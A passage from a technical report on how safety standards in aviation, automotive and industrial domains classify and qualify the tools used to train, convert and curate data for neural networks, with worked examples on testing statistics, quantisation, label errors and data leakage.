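If nothing checks the converter's output, all of these schemes treat the converter as a tool that could put a dangerous error into the product. They differ in how much the function's level matters. If the runway detector's network moved to the level A autopilot, the converter would need TQL-1. The car company's converter would be TCL3 even for an ASIL A function, though the preferred qualification methods would be different. Under the current IEC 61508, the press's converter would be T3 whatever the function's level.

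Once the comparison is in place, the answers differ because the schemes classify different things. In aviation and cars, the result depends on the whole workflow, so a reliable later step can remove the need for qualification. In the current IEC 61508, the class depends on what the converter produces, and checking the output doesn't change the class. The draft third edition takes account of both the workflow and what the converter produces, and still requires some evidence about the converter at SIL 3.

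The comparison program also has to be classified. In aviation, it needs TQL-5 at level C because it automates verification. Under the current IEC 61508, it is a T2 tool. Under ISO 26262, it could be TCL3, because there may be no other check that would reveal a difference it misses. ZVEI's example of a code generator with a special checking tool gives the generator TCL1 but doesn't classify the checking tool, although much of the work would go into that tool.

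If the companies only run the original and converted networks on 1,000 images and compare the answers, they could miss an error that affects other images. The carmaker might then justify only TD2, which leads to TCL2 and some qualification. In the draft IEC 61508, checking results derived from the converter's output, rather than the output itself, would raise the requirement from TUS-1 to TUS-2.

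The carmaker would also have to repeat the assessment if it dropped the comparison to save time, even if the converter hadn't changed. ZVEI warns that removing a redundant tool can invalidate the argument for a low TCL.

### Newer standards on AI

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles and includes a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and tools. According to Validas, it relies on the tool confidence procedure in ISO 26262 and adds a list of desirable data properties that developers can use to identify possible tool errors. For traceability, for example, a developer might ask whether a script could lose the link between an image and the flight it came from. Developers can then rate the chance of detecting that error as they would under ISO 26262. The list makes the procedure easier to apply to data tools but doesn't create a new scale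 of tool levels.

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), is still in its second edition. The consultancy Omnex (2026) expects the third edition in the second quarter of 2028 and lists the validation of machine learning, including training data, among the gaps that the standard's committees need to address.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on functional safety and AI, separates AI inside a product from AI used to develop one. Within each, it distinguishes systems that make decisions automatically from those that only assist people. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, but for class II they are sufficient only with additional methods. For class III, no adequate set of methods is known.

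The report offers guidance only, and a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn it into requirements. According to draft text on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the third edition of IEC 61508 would cover class I algorithms by itself and class II algorithms only in combination with TS 22440. A trained network that detects hands in a press would probably be class II, so its developers would need both documents. The converter's arithmetic is conventional software, and the tool requirements in IEC 61508 could apply to it without special treatment for AI.

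### Supplier agreements under the EU AI Act

Many of these procedures require information that only a tool's supplier has, such as the tool's known errors or test records. Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act gives developers of high-risk AI systems a legal basis for getting it. A third party that supplies tools, services, components or processes for such a system must make a written agreement with the system's provider, the company legally responsible for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Trade secrets remain protected, so a supplier might not have to hand over its source code.

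The article doesn't set a qualification level or require the supplier to develop its tool in a particular way. A converter's vendor could meet its obligations by providing a list of known defects and answering questions about them, if that is what the provider needs.

The Act exempts third parties that make tools or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless they are supplying a general-purpose AI model. This exemption covers most popular training frameworks. The provider must still meet all its own obligations and find the missing evidence itself, for instance by testing the framework. According to the Act's introductory recitals, a company that sells such software, or makes money from it through paid support, can't rely on the exemption.

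The article doesn't apply to the runway detector or the pedestrian detector, because the Act leaves aircraft, cars and trains largely to their own safety laws. It would apply to an AI safety component that helps control a gas or electricity network. The obligations for such systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI in regulated products that the Act covers directly, the new date is 2 August 2028. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

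## Tools that train the model and convert it for the target computer

Checking a converter's output can reduce or remove the need to qualify the converter, because the trained network it receives serves as a reference. The converter should produce the same network in another form, so if the two disagree by more than the rounding error the developers agreed to accept, something has gone wrong. A compiler also has a reference, the source code it translates.

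A training framework starts with random weights and labelled images and produces perhaps 25 million numbers. There is usually no correct set of values to check them against, because nobody knows in advance what the numbers should be. If the developers train the runway detector twice from different starting weights, they get two different networks, and both may be good enough.

One exception is ACAS Xu, a drone collision-avoidance system. The MLEAP consortium, a group led by industry and testing bodies that studied how to approve machine learning in aviation, used it as a test case. The system's neural network is meant to reproduce an existing set of lookup tables, so developers can compare its output with the right answer at every entry. No such table exists for finding runways in camera images.

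### Is a training framework a development tool?

The training framework can be treated as a criterion 1 tool under DO-178C because that criterion covers tools whose output becomes part of the airborne software, and the trained weights are installed on the aircraft. Pothon's examples of such tools include generators of parameter data, a description that fits a training framework well. If nobody verifies its output, the framework behind the level C detector needs TQL-3, and the one behind the level A autopilot needs TQL-1.

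One way around this is to treat the weights as requirements. Dmitriev and colleagues propose that engineers train the network at system level, before software development begins, and hand it over as a design from which programmers write the code. DO-178C's criterion for tools that write part of the software then no longer obviously applies. The idea comes from an example in DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development. Developers could instead load the weights as a parameter data file, but they would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues reject this option because they consider such verification impossible for a large network.

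This solution works in theory, but the framework still produces the same numbers, and a fault in it can still make the network misplace the runway. The proposal was also meant for level D. At level C, the framework would avoid one set of objectives, but the network would be subject to those for low-level requirements.

A better argument for leaving these tools unqualified is that developers test the finished network anyway. Aviation projects usually leave their compilers unqualified because they test the compiled code. But engineers have already reviewed the source code, so those tests mainly have to catch translation mistakes. Nobody has reviewed an original version of the network, so testing has to show, more or less on its own, that the weights work as intended.

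*Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) reviews DO-330 together with DO-200B, a standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases. It proposes extending the qualification criteria specifically to cover training and data management tools. It also suggests using tool qualification to compensate for some known gaps in verifying networks. This reverses the usual logic of DO-330, in which a tool need not be qualified if its output is thoroughly verified.

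### How much can a test prove?

Whether testing can replace qualification depends partly on how much testing is possible. If the detector fails on a fraction *p* of approaches, the chance that it completes *n* independent approaches without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below *p*, the developers need this chance to be at most 0.05, which takes about 3/*p* approaches without a failure.

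| Failure probability to rule out | Approaches needed, with no failures | One test aircraft flying ten a day | 100 airliners recording four a day each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months | 8 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 82 years | 2 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 820,000 years | 20,000 years |

A single failure raises the number needed to about 4.7/*p*, or 4,700 approaches for the first row.

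No rule requires these numbers, since a software level is not a failure rate. But the second and third rows are of the same order of magnitude as the rates the FAA expects for major and catastrophic conditions, though the FAA's rates are per flight hour, not per approach. A manufacturer with access to an airline's recordings could conceivably reach the second row, but nobody will reach the third.

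The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. At 20 frames a second, a two-minute approach produces 2,400 frames, so 3,000 frames cover little more than one approach and share the same runway, weather and dirt on the lens. Counting each approach as one trial is better, but 3,000 landings at one airport still provide little evidence about performance at other airports.

The trials must also be representative, which is harder to establish. The MLEAP consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, then tested methods for assessing these two properties. None of the methods could isolate even a few of the factors, and all needed careful expert interpretation. The reliability of the 95% figure therefore depends on someone's judgement that the recorded approaches resemble future ones.

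Repeated testing weakens the result further. If a team trains 20 networks, each with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 approaches, each network has about a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-approach test. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. EASA warns that changing the data or training settings after a poor test result may invalidate the test set and require a new one. At ten approaches a day, collecting a new set would take another ten months.

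Theory offers a possible alternative to all this flying. EASA asks developers for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network can do on new images than on its training images. One classical bound on this gap is

√[(*d* ln(2*N*/*d*) + ln(1/*δ*)) / *N*]

where *N* is the number of training images, *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong, and *d* measures how complicated a pattern this family of networks can fit. With *d* at one million, which is modest for a modern network, ten million images and *δ* = 0.05, the bound is about 0.55. A network that made no errors in training could still be wrong on 55% of new images. Getting the bound down to one percentage point would take roughly 124 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks, and suggests bounds calculated from test results, which don't depend on the network's complexity.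 The 3/*p* rule is a bound of that kind, so the developers are back to counting approaches.

However, none of this is a good reason to require TQL-3 for the framework. Even a faultless framework can produce a network that fails on unfamiliar images. The MLEAP consortium's target for a network that finds damage on aircraft was 95% accuracy, and a network at that level would probably make far more ordinary errors than errors caused by a rare framework fault. Developers need the test to catch the ordinary errors, and it also catches many framework faults. Where the test isn't strong enough, as at level A, qualifying the framework would make up only a small part of the shortfall.

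### Framework faults that a good score can hide

A test that averages over all conditions can miss a framework fault that causes failures mainly in one of them. Frameworks often vary the brightness of training images so that the network learns to handle different light. If a fault stops the darkest variations from being applied, the detector might fail on half of its approaches to wet runways at night. If such approaches make up one in 2,000 of the total, the overall failure rate is one in 4,000, and the detector has a 47% chance of passing a test of 3,000 approaches. The detector would then fail less than once in 1,000 approaches overall, as claimed, but on half of those to wet runways at night, which some crews make regularly.

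Other faults look like random variation between training runs. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained networks repeatedly under identical settings. Even with the deliberate random choices fixed, accuracy varied by up to 2.9% between runs, and by up to 52.4% for a single class of image. The remaining variation came from the implementation, for instance from the order in which parallel processors add up numbers. Variation of this size could easily hide a fault that lowers the detector's accuracy by two points.

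A test can also miss errors in outputs that it doesn't score. For example, the detector might report its confidence in each marking, and the output check might discard those with low confidence. If the framework calculates the training error for the confidence value incorrectly, the markings could be accurate but the confidence much too high. The output check would then let through the few bad markings it was supposed to discard. The harness should therefore compare reported confidence with actual accuracy.

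Running a separate test harness on the aircraft's computer avoids using a framework to check its own output, but the results apply only to the network tested. If the developers retrain the detector, those results don't cover the new weights.

Although nobody knows the correct final weights, developers can check individual steps of training. The framework repeatedly calculates a gradient, which is how quickly the error changes as each weight changes, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. For example, a network with a single weight of 3 and an input of 2 outputs 6. If the correct answer is 5, the squared error is 1. By calculus, the gradient is 2 × (6 − 5) × 2 = 4. Without calculus, a checker can try weights of 3.01 and 2.99, which give errors of 1.0404 and 0.9604. The error changes by 0.08 when the weight changes by 0.02, which also gives a gradient of 4, so a framework that calculates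 2 has a fault.

Such checks take little effort and are good at finding arithmetic mistakes. They don't show that the whole training run did what the engineers intended, because a framework can calculate every gradient correctly and still skip a tenth of the images.

### From trained weights to machine code

Once training ends, the detector still has to get onto the aircraft's computer, which usually takes four steps:

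1. **Export** writes the network's structure and weights to a file that other programs can read. It also removes the parts needed only for training, such as the gradients.
2. **Quantisation** replaces the 32-bit weights with smaller numbers, typically 8-bit integers, to save memory and time.
3. **Code generation** turns the network into source code, or into a data file that the inference library reads.
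4. **Compilation** turns the source code into instructions for the processor, often after merging or reordering operations to make them faster.

Quantisation changes the network most visibly. A simple method divides each weight by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number between −127 and 127. If the largest weight is 0.635, the step is 0.005, and a weight of 0.1234 becomes 25 steps, or 0.125. If the same layer also contains an outlier of 6.35, the step grows to 0.05. Every other weight in the layer is then stored less precisely, and 0.1234 becomes two steps, or 0.1.

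The quantiser also has to choose a range for the intermediate results, usually by running the model on sample images. If none of them shows a snow-covered airfield in sunlight, such a scene may later produce values outside the range, and the program will cut them off. The error would come from the choice of samples, even though the quantiser worked as designed.

Even the reordering in the last step can change the results, because computers round after each operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Few sums in a network are this extreme, but small differences are normal, and a test for identical decimals would report many of them as faults.

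A single program may cover several of these steps. *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE* (Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues) describes a French open platform that can import or train a network and then generate optimised code for it. Developers who use one platform for everything should run their comparisons with a different tool, in case the same faulty routine affects both sides of the comparison.

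### Exact and approximate replication

Exact replication means that the converted network gives the same output as the original for every input. Approximate replication allows differences up to a stated tolerance. The distinction affects how much of the earlier evidence the developers can keep. After exact replication, the test results for the original network apply to the converted one in full. After approximate replication, they apply with a margin:

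error of the converted network ≤ error of the original + difference between the two

If the original detector marks a runway edge within 6 pixels of its true position, and conversion never moves the marking by more than 1 pixel, the converted detector marks the edge within 7 pixels. The 1-pixel limit is difficult to establish because comparing the two detectors on sample images can't show that it always holds.

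Near a threshold, even a change in score that is within tolerance can change the detector's decision. If the detector reports a runway whenever its score reaches 0.5, and conversion lowers a score from 0.503 to 0.498, the runway disappears from the display. The developers therefore have to compare the final decisions as well as the scores.

An 8-bit network can't exactly replicate a 32-bit one, but developers can quantise the network first, run all their accuracy tests on the quantised version, and require the remaining steps to replicate that version exactly. Identical results on two processors are a realistic goal because integer addition gives the same answer in any order, as long as nothing overflows. Any difference is then a fault, so the developers don't have to agree on a tolerance.

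EASA's guidance fits this approach well. During implementation, it allows only optimisations that leave the network's behaviour and performance unchanged, within the tolerances the developers set. Any other optimisation goes back to the learning phase, where the tests on the trained network will cover it.

### Comparison tests and verified compilers

A comparison test runs the original and converted networks on the same inputs. It takes far less work than an accuracy test because the original network's outputs serve as the expected answers, so the inputs don't need labels. At 20 frames a second, the aircraft's computer can process 300,000 frames in just over four hours.

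The frames don't have to be realistic, because many converter faults affect every layer of a certain type or size and will show up on almost any image. Other faults depend on the values, so the developers should include all-black and all-white frames, random noise, and images chosen to push intermediate results to their limits. They should also compare the results layer by layer, because a later layer can hide an earlier error.

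Sometimes the fault is in the framework rather than the converter. Suppose the framework pads the edges of an image with ones when its manual specifies zeros. During training, the network learns to work with the wrong border. A converter that follows the manual then gives the network a border it wasn't trained on, and the network becomes less accurate near the edges. The comparison reveals the disagreement, but the developers have to work out which program caused it. Correcting the converted network's borders without retraining it could be the wrong fix.

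For compilers, a mathematical proof can replace part of this testing. CompCert, a C compiler developed by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as its source code specifies. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) fed randomly generated programs to a range of compilers over three years and reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed and silently generated wrong code on some valid programs. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only one in which they could no longer find wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time spent on the search.

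CompCert's proof starts with the C code, so if the code generator swaps two layers, CompCert will faithfully compile the wrong network. It also doesn't produce code for the graphics processors that many networks use. For the detector, it would be sensible to generate plain C code, compare its results with those of the quantised network, and then compile it with CompCert. The compiled code would run more slowly, because CompCert optimises less aggressively than ordinary compilers.

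### Defects in frameworks and deep-learning compilers

One way researchers have counted faults in these tools is by studying bugs that users and maintainers have already reported. *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,000 such bugs from the frameworks TensorFlow, PyTorch, MXNet and DL4J. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Compiler Bugs* (Shen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) analysed 603 from TVM, Glow and nGraph, which are compilers that translate networks for particular processors.

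Others look for new bugs. *NNSmith* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) generates random but valid networks, runs them through several tools and compares the outputs. This is the comparison test described above, with generated networks in place of the detector. It found 72 new bugs in TVM, TensorRT, ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, of which the maintainers had confirmed 58 and fixed 51 when the paper appeared.

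These counts show that faults in widely used tools are common enough to plan for. They don't give the probability that a fault affects the runway detector, which uses only a small part of each tool. They also don't show which tool is best, since a popular tool has more users to report its bugs. The counts are for versions that are now several years old.

A converter crash matters much less than a wrong result, because developers will notice a crash and work around it, but they will notice a slightly wrong layer in a working network only if they look. It is therefore worth searching the tool's public bug list for wrong results that involve the detector's own layer types and number formats, and adding each one to the comparison test. TQL-5 already requires users to analyse a tool's known problems, and open-source projects make this easier than many vendors do.

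### What EASA asks of these tools

EASA's 2024 concept paper does not give training tools a level of their own. Its central demand is that developers document "the credit sought from the training environment" and qualify that environment accordingly. In certification, taking credit for something means using it as evidence. The paper suggests no method for meeting this objective, although it does for most of the others. Several of the other objectives also affect the tools:

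| Objective | What developers have to do | Tools mainly affected |
|---|---|---|
| LM-03 | State what they rely on the training environment for, and qualify it to match | Training framework, drivers and training cluster |
| LM-07 | Provide evidence that training is reproducible | Training framework |
| LM-11 | Analyse how far the result depends on small changes in the data, the starting weights and similar choices | Training framework |
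| LM-06 | Document optimisations made after training that may change behaviour, and assess their effects | Quantiser |
| IMP-04 | Identify every later transformation and the tools it needs, and validate its effects | Exporter, converter |
| IMP-06 | Verify that the transformations have not harmed the properties the network must keep | Converter, code generator, compiler |
| IMP-07 | Assess differences between the training platform and the one used to verify the converted network | Mathematical libraries and hardware |
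| IMP-08 | Repeat the performance test on the converted network | Test harness |

Developers can skip IMP-07 if they verify all the network's properties on the aircraft's own computer, which is another reason to test there. For IMP-06, EASA expects them to need specialised methods such as mathematical proof, but notes in its discussion of robustness that such proofs currently seem limited to small regions around particular inputs. For a large quantised network, it is probably infeasible to prove that conversion never moves a marking by more than a pixel in any possible image.

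The dispute over training frameworks is more manageable when considered in terms of credit. If the developers rely entirely on separate tests of the finished network, they take little credit for the framework, and there is little to qualify. But they may be taking more credit than they realise, because EASA also wants training curves, results on validation data, and estimates of how much the results vary. If the framework calculates these figures, it is also acting as a verification tool. Under DO-178C's criteria, that use would call for TQL-5 at level C, which the developers could meet by testing the framework on results with known scores. This is much less work than TQL-3, which would cover the framework's ability to write the weights.

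EASA (2026) included the same principle in a paper it presented to Asian and Pacific regulators in September. Tools may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their outputs. Otherwise, the level of qualification should match the risk. The passage is about tools that use AI, but the reasoning applies equally well to a converter or a training framework. A converter's output can be fully verified, but any test of a training framework's output covers only a sample of what the weights can do, so a strict reader could insist on some qualification of the framework however good the test results are.

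None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first formal proposal for AI rules, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and that a second proposal will apply them to individual areas of aviation. Comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses. Consultation on the third issue of the concept paper ended on 12 August 2026.

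### The draft industry standard

ED-324/ARP6983 should eventually provide more detail, but it is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish it in June 2026. They were then working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and expected to hold a second in March 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the responsible working group's web page, lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, so even if the standard appears on time, its first users will have to do without them for about six months.

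The seventh draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers can't use the standard if the hazard assessment gives a level above C. It covers the runway detector but not the autopilot in fog.

SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of that draft describes a performance-based approach, in which a network is safe if it meets set thresholds with an acceptable rate of error. It does not assign qualification levels to training tools. This approach supports judging the network by its test results, whatever framework produced it. It also makes the quality of the test data and test harness more important, because flaws in either could make a network appear to meet the thresholds when it does not.

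### Can anyone qualify an open-source framework?

New versions of the popular frameworks come out several times a year, but a qualification applies to one version in one environment. Developers can choose a version and keep it so that the qualification still applies. They would also have to keep the same drivers, mathematical libraries and probably graphics processors, since all of these can affect the weights. EASA already expects developers to control versions, archive their material and be able to reproduce their results.

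Freezing the whole environment works for a few years, but an aircraft can stay in service for thirty. The developers may want to retrain the detector when airports adopt a new type of runway lighting. By then the old processors may have failed, and the old framework may not run on new ones. The developers would have to assess a new environment and would have missed years of bug fixes.

The size of the framework is a bigger obstacle than its rate of change. At TQL-4 and stricter levels, the makers' requirements have to cover every function. A general-purpose framework has thousands of functions, and the detector may need only a few dozen. Volunteers and outside companies wrote much of the code without such requirements. An aircraft company could produce the missing documents for one version at great expense, and then have to repeat much of the work for the next.

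At TQL-5, the user needs to define and test only the functions that the project relies on, so an open-source framework could qualify for a narrow use, such as calculating validation scores. This wouldn't satisfy someone who insists that writing the weights is a criterion 1 activity. The most practical way to meet that objection is probably a small, separate program that repeats part of the training. The framework saves its weights before and after randomly chosen steps, and the program recalculates the change from the same images. By the 3/*p* rule, checking 300 steps gives a 95% chance of catching a fault that visibly affects at least 1% of steps. The program needs to implement only the functions that the detector uses and can run slowly, so it can be kept simple enough to review properly. It would miss a fault that affected only a few steps, but later training would often correct the damage.

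This doesn't help if part of the training happened somewhere else. Developers often begin with a network that another organisation trained on ordinary photographs, then train it further on their own images. This is called transfer learning, and it works because the early layers recognise edges and colours that are useful for many tasks. Developers often freeze those layers, so some of the detector's weights would be unchanged from the other organisation's training, which used an unknown version of its framework.

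For transfer learning, EASA applies all its training objectives and asks for particular attention to the version and documentation of the starting network. If developers use a bought or open-source network without retraining it, they can rely on the supplier's documents for several of the objectives, including the one on the training environment. If the documents aren't good enough, those objectives apply in full, and the developers would have to either qualify an environment they have never had access to or train the detector from scratch on their own images.

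## Data curation scripts and the data they produce

If the developers train the detector from scratch, they know where every image came from, but they also do all the data curation, which means collecting, filtering, labelling, transforming and splitting the data that trains and tests the model. They do much of this with scripts, short programs that an engineer may write in an afternoon and run only a few times.

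A short script can matter as much as flight code, because training data shapes what the network does and test data determines which of its faults testing can reveal. Suppose a script deletes every unlabelled frame on the assumption that someone skipped it by mistake. Some of those frames are unlabelled because the labellers couldn't find the runway in the fog, so the script removes the thickest fog from both the training set and the test set. The remaining frames all look fine, and the runway detector gets an excellent score without being tested in the thickest fog.

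### Classifying scripts by the data they affect

A script that prepares only training data acts like a development tool, because a fault in it can insert an error into the network. If a script prepares only test data, a fault in it can hide an error but not insert one, so the script acts like a verification tool. A fault in a script that prepares both kinds of data can insert an error and also hide it.

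| Script | Data affected | Example of a fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness script | Training | Never darkens an image | The network does badly at dusk, and the test can show it |
| Test filter | Test | Discards blurred frames | Nobody finds out how the network handles blur |
| Label converter | Both | Drops the labels of distant runways | The network learns to ignore distant runways, and the test counts this as correct |
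| Splitting script | Both | Puts all the snow in the training set | Nobody tests the network on snow |

The classification applies to each use of a script, rather than to the script itself. For example, an engineer who wrote a label converter for the training data may save time by reusing it, unchanged, on the test data. The converter can then insert the same errors into both sets of labels, which hides those errors from the test.

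Processing that also happens in flight has to be identical everywhere, so writing a separate script for each set isn't always appropriate. ECSS gives the example of rescaling values by their minimum and maximum: developers should calculate these limits from the training set and use the same ones for the test set and in service. Sharing scripts is more dangerous in steps that create the answers, such as labelling.

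DO-178C's criteria do not fit these scripts neatly. Training images are not part of the airborne software, so criterion 1, read literally, excludes the label converter, even though the network learns the converter's mistakes. If the scripts were classified by their effects, those that process the level C detector's training data would need TQL-3, and those that process only its test data would need TQL-5.

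### Two ways for 1% of the labels to be wrong

Consider a simpler network that only answers whether a frame contains a runway. It gives the wrong answer in 0.1% of frames. The people who labelled the test set made careless slips in 1% of frames, unrelated to what the frames show. The test records an error when the network is right and the label is wrong, or the other way round:

0.999 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.01098

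The measured error is therefore about 1.1%, eleven times the true figure. In a test of 100,000 frames, the network and the labels disagree on 1,098. The label is wrong in 999 of these and the network in the other 99. The test misses one more network error because the label for that frame is also wrong, and with only two possible answers, the two agree.

This could make the developers reject a good network, which is expensive but not dangerous. It is also easy to correct, because people can re-examine the 1,098 disagreements without looking at the other 98,902 frames.

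Suppose a script, rather than a careless person, caused the wrong labels. It writes "no runway" for every snow-covered runway, and such runways appear in 1% of frames. The same script also labelled the training set, so the network has learned to answer "no runway" whenever there is snow. If the network makes no other mistakes, its answers match every test label, so the measured error is zero although the true error is 1%. Re-examining the frames where the network and the labels disagree won't reveal the problem, because they agree on every frame.

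With this test, the developers would even discard a network that recognised snow-covered runways correctly, because its measured error would be 1%. An average error of 1% also understates the danger, since the network they chose instead would fail every time there was snow.

In both cases 1% of the test labels are wrong, but the errors in only one case follow a pattern that the network can learn. Careless slips mostly don't follow such a pattern. A faulty script makes the same mistake whenever the same conditions occur, so its errors are more likely to be learnable and therefore dangerous.

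### How often labels are wrong

Wrong labels are common even in datasets that thousands of researchers have used. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs for comparing image classifiers. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. These errors carry over into test sets derived from ImageNet, so a company that buys or borrows a dataset may also get mistakes from an older one.

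Guo (2026) counts slightly differently in *Hard or Mislabeled?* and puts the share at 11.1%, but it was 61% among the images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. As in the first example, when good networks disagree with a label, the label is often wrong, so re-examining disagreements is an efficient way to find careless labelling errors.

The corrected labels are also open to dispute. Guo found that two independent relabellings of ImageNet agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. Volkov and colleagues trained their own annotators and still had to revise the instructions repeatedly as new borderline cases appeared.

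Datasets that mark where objects are are a closer comparison for the runway detector. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, re-annotated four such datasets, including KITTI, a set of street scenes filmed from a car. If every visible object should have a box, the number of boxes missing from KITTI is 57.4% of the number originally there. If only clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels high count, the figure is 2.4%. The detector's developers also have to decide which runways to label when they are still only a few pixels wide, and missing labels cannot be counted until they write that rule down.

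Under the stricter count, 5.5% of KITTI's boxes were misplaced, more than twice the share of missing boxes. Misplaced boxes are more worrying for the detector because they train the network to misplace the runway.

Penquitt and colleagues also found that correcting the labels changed the networks' scores but mostly not their ranking. That is reassuring for researchers who want to know which network is best. It is less so for developers who have to show that one network meets a fixed threshold. (An audit of ten test sets in 2021, which Guo cites, had found that label errors could change rankings too.)

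An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate in one category. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports errors in about 10.5% of a widely used set of scanned documents, but in 31% of those labelled as letters, mainly because letters are hard to tell from memos. The labels for a detector could likewise be 99% correct overall but much less accurate for snow.

### Frames from one flight in both sets

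Even perfect labels don't make up for a splitting script that makes the test too easy. Suppose the developers have recorded 100 approaches of 2,400 frames each. The script shuffles all 240,000 frames and puts 80% in the training set and 20% in the test set. Every approach has frames in both sets, and 96% (1 − 0.2²) of the test frames have an immediate neighbour in the training set. At 140 knots, the aeroplane moves only 3.6 metres between consecutive frames.

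Suppose the network marks the runway correctly in 99% of frames from approaches it has trained on, but in 90% of frames from new ones. The score on the shuffled test is 99%. If the script instead assigns 80 whole approaches to training and 20 to testing, the score is 90%, which is the accuracy the crew would get on a new flight.

Engineers call this data leakage: information that the network won't have in service has reached it before the test. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, explains how large the effect can be, using short segments cut from longer radio recordings of drones. In Shulman's model, each segment has three parts:

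segment = signal of the drone type + background of the recording + random noise

The background identifies the recording, though it does not itself show the drone's type. Since each recording contains only one type, a classifier can learn which recording goes with which type and ignore the drone. A simple linear classifier can do this perfectly if the number of recordings is roughly no greater than the number of features in each segment. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, which is more than the number of recorded flights in any project.

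Shulman tested the model on artificial data with eight recordings of each type, where the best possible accuracy on a new recording was about 65%. With a strong background, accuracy was 100% when the data was split by segment and 50%, no better than guessing, when it was split by whole recording. With no background, the figures were 63% and 62%. Leakage therefore inflates a score most when the task is hard and the recordings are easy to recognise.

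Results on real recordings were similar. When Shulman held out whole recordings from a public dataset, a combined accuracy score for telling two drone models apart fell from 0.74 to 0.46, the level of chance. The score for detecting whether a drone was present barely changed, but the dataset had only one recording without a drone, so parts of that recording were still in both the training and test data.

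Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, found a similar drop in aerial infrared images. Their detector found 32.7% of people under the dataset's published split, in which all 39 blocks of recordings appeared in both sets, and 12.3% when whole blocks were held out. They had to infer the blocks from frame numbers, and they had tuned one component on some of the held-out frames, so the difference isn't a clean measure of leakage.

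In one release of another dataset, which shows people in mountain landscapes, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images. Some places that seemed to appear only in the test set were training locations under another name. A script that correctly split the images by location name would still have let training images into the test set.

Leakage has been a known problem for years and is still common. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected reports of errors affecting 329 papers across 17 scientific fields, and leakage occurred in every field. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) examined a well-known archive of 128 time-series datasets and found that the test set was not independent of the training set in 41 of them. For 65 datasets, the records were too incomplete to check whether the two sets shared sources.

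How developers should split the data depends on what they want to claim. *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* distinguishes two tasks. Recognising a category in new subjects requires keeping each subject in one set, while recognising a known subject again requires new recordings of that subject in the test set. If airlines will use the detector only at the 40 airports in its training data, holding out whole flights is enough, but if they may use it anywhere, the developers need to hold out whole airports. *A2A-UAV* (2026), a dataset of drones filmed from the air, keeps each recording in one set, but two recordings of the same scene could still end up in different sets.

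Splitting the data properly also shows how little test data there is. The 48,000 test frames come from only 20 approaches, so even if the function fails on none of them, the test rules out only failure rates above about 15% per approach.

### What the guidance asks for

Most guidance is meant to keep the test data separate from development. ECSS advises using the test set only once, to evaluate the best candidate network, and storing every split so that others can repeat the work. Artificially altered copies of images should never go into the test set. If a script duplicates rare frames before splitting the data, copies of the same frame can end up in both the training and test sets. ECSS treats a suspiciously good score followed by poor performance in service as a typical sign of leakage.

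ECSS says developers will have to validate and verify any scripts that automate tests with unfamiliar inputs at system level, such as a test that shows a runway detector a motorway. This is one of the few places where guidance addresses the script itself.

In task 8 of the US Navy's *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems*, Nagy (2022) asks whether randomly chosen test data will be set aside from the curated data before any developer uses it. Setting the data aside stops developers from tuning the network to the test. It doesn't prevent leakage between frames of one flight, because random selection can put some of those frames in the training set and others in the test set. It also doesn't reveal the mislabelled snow, because both sets come from the same curation.

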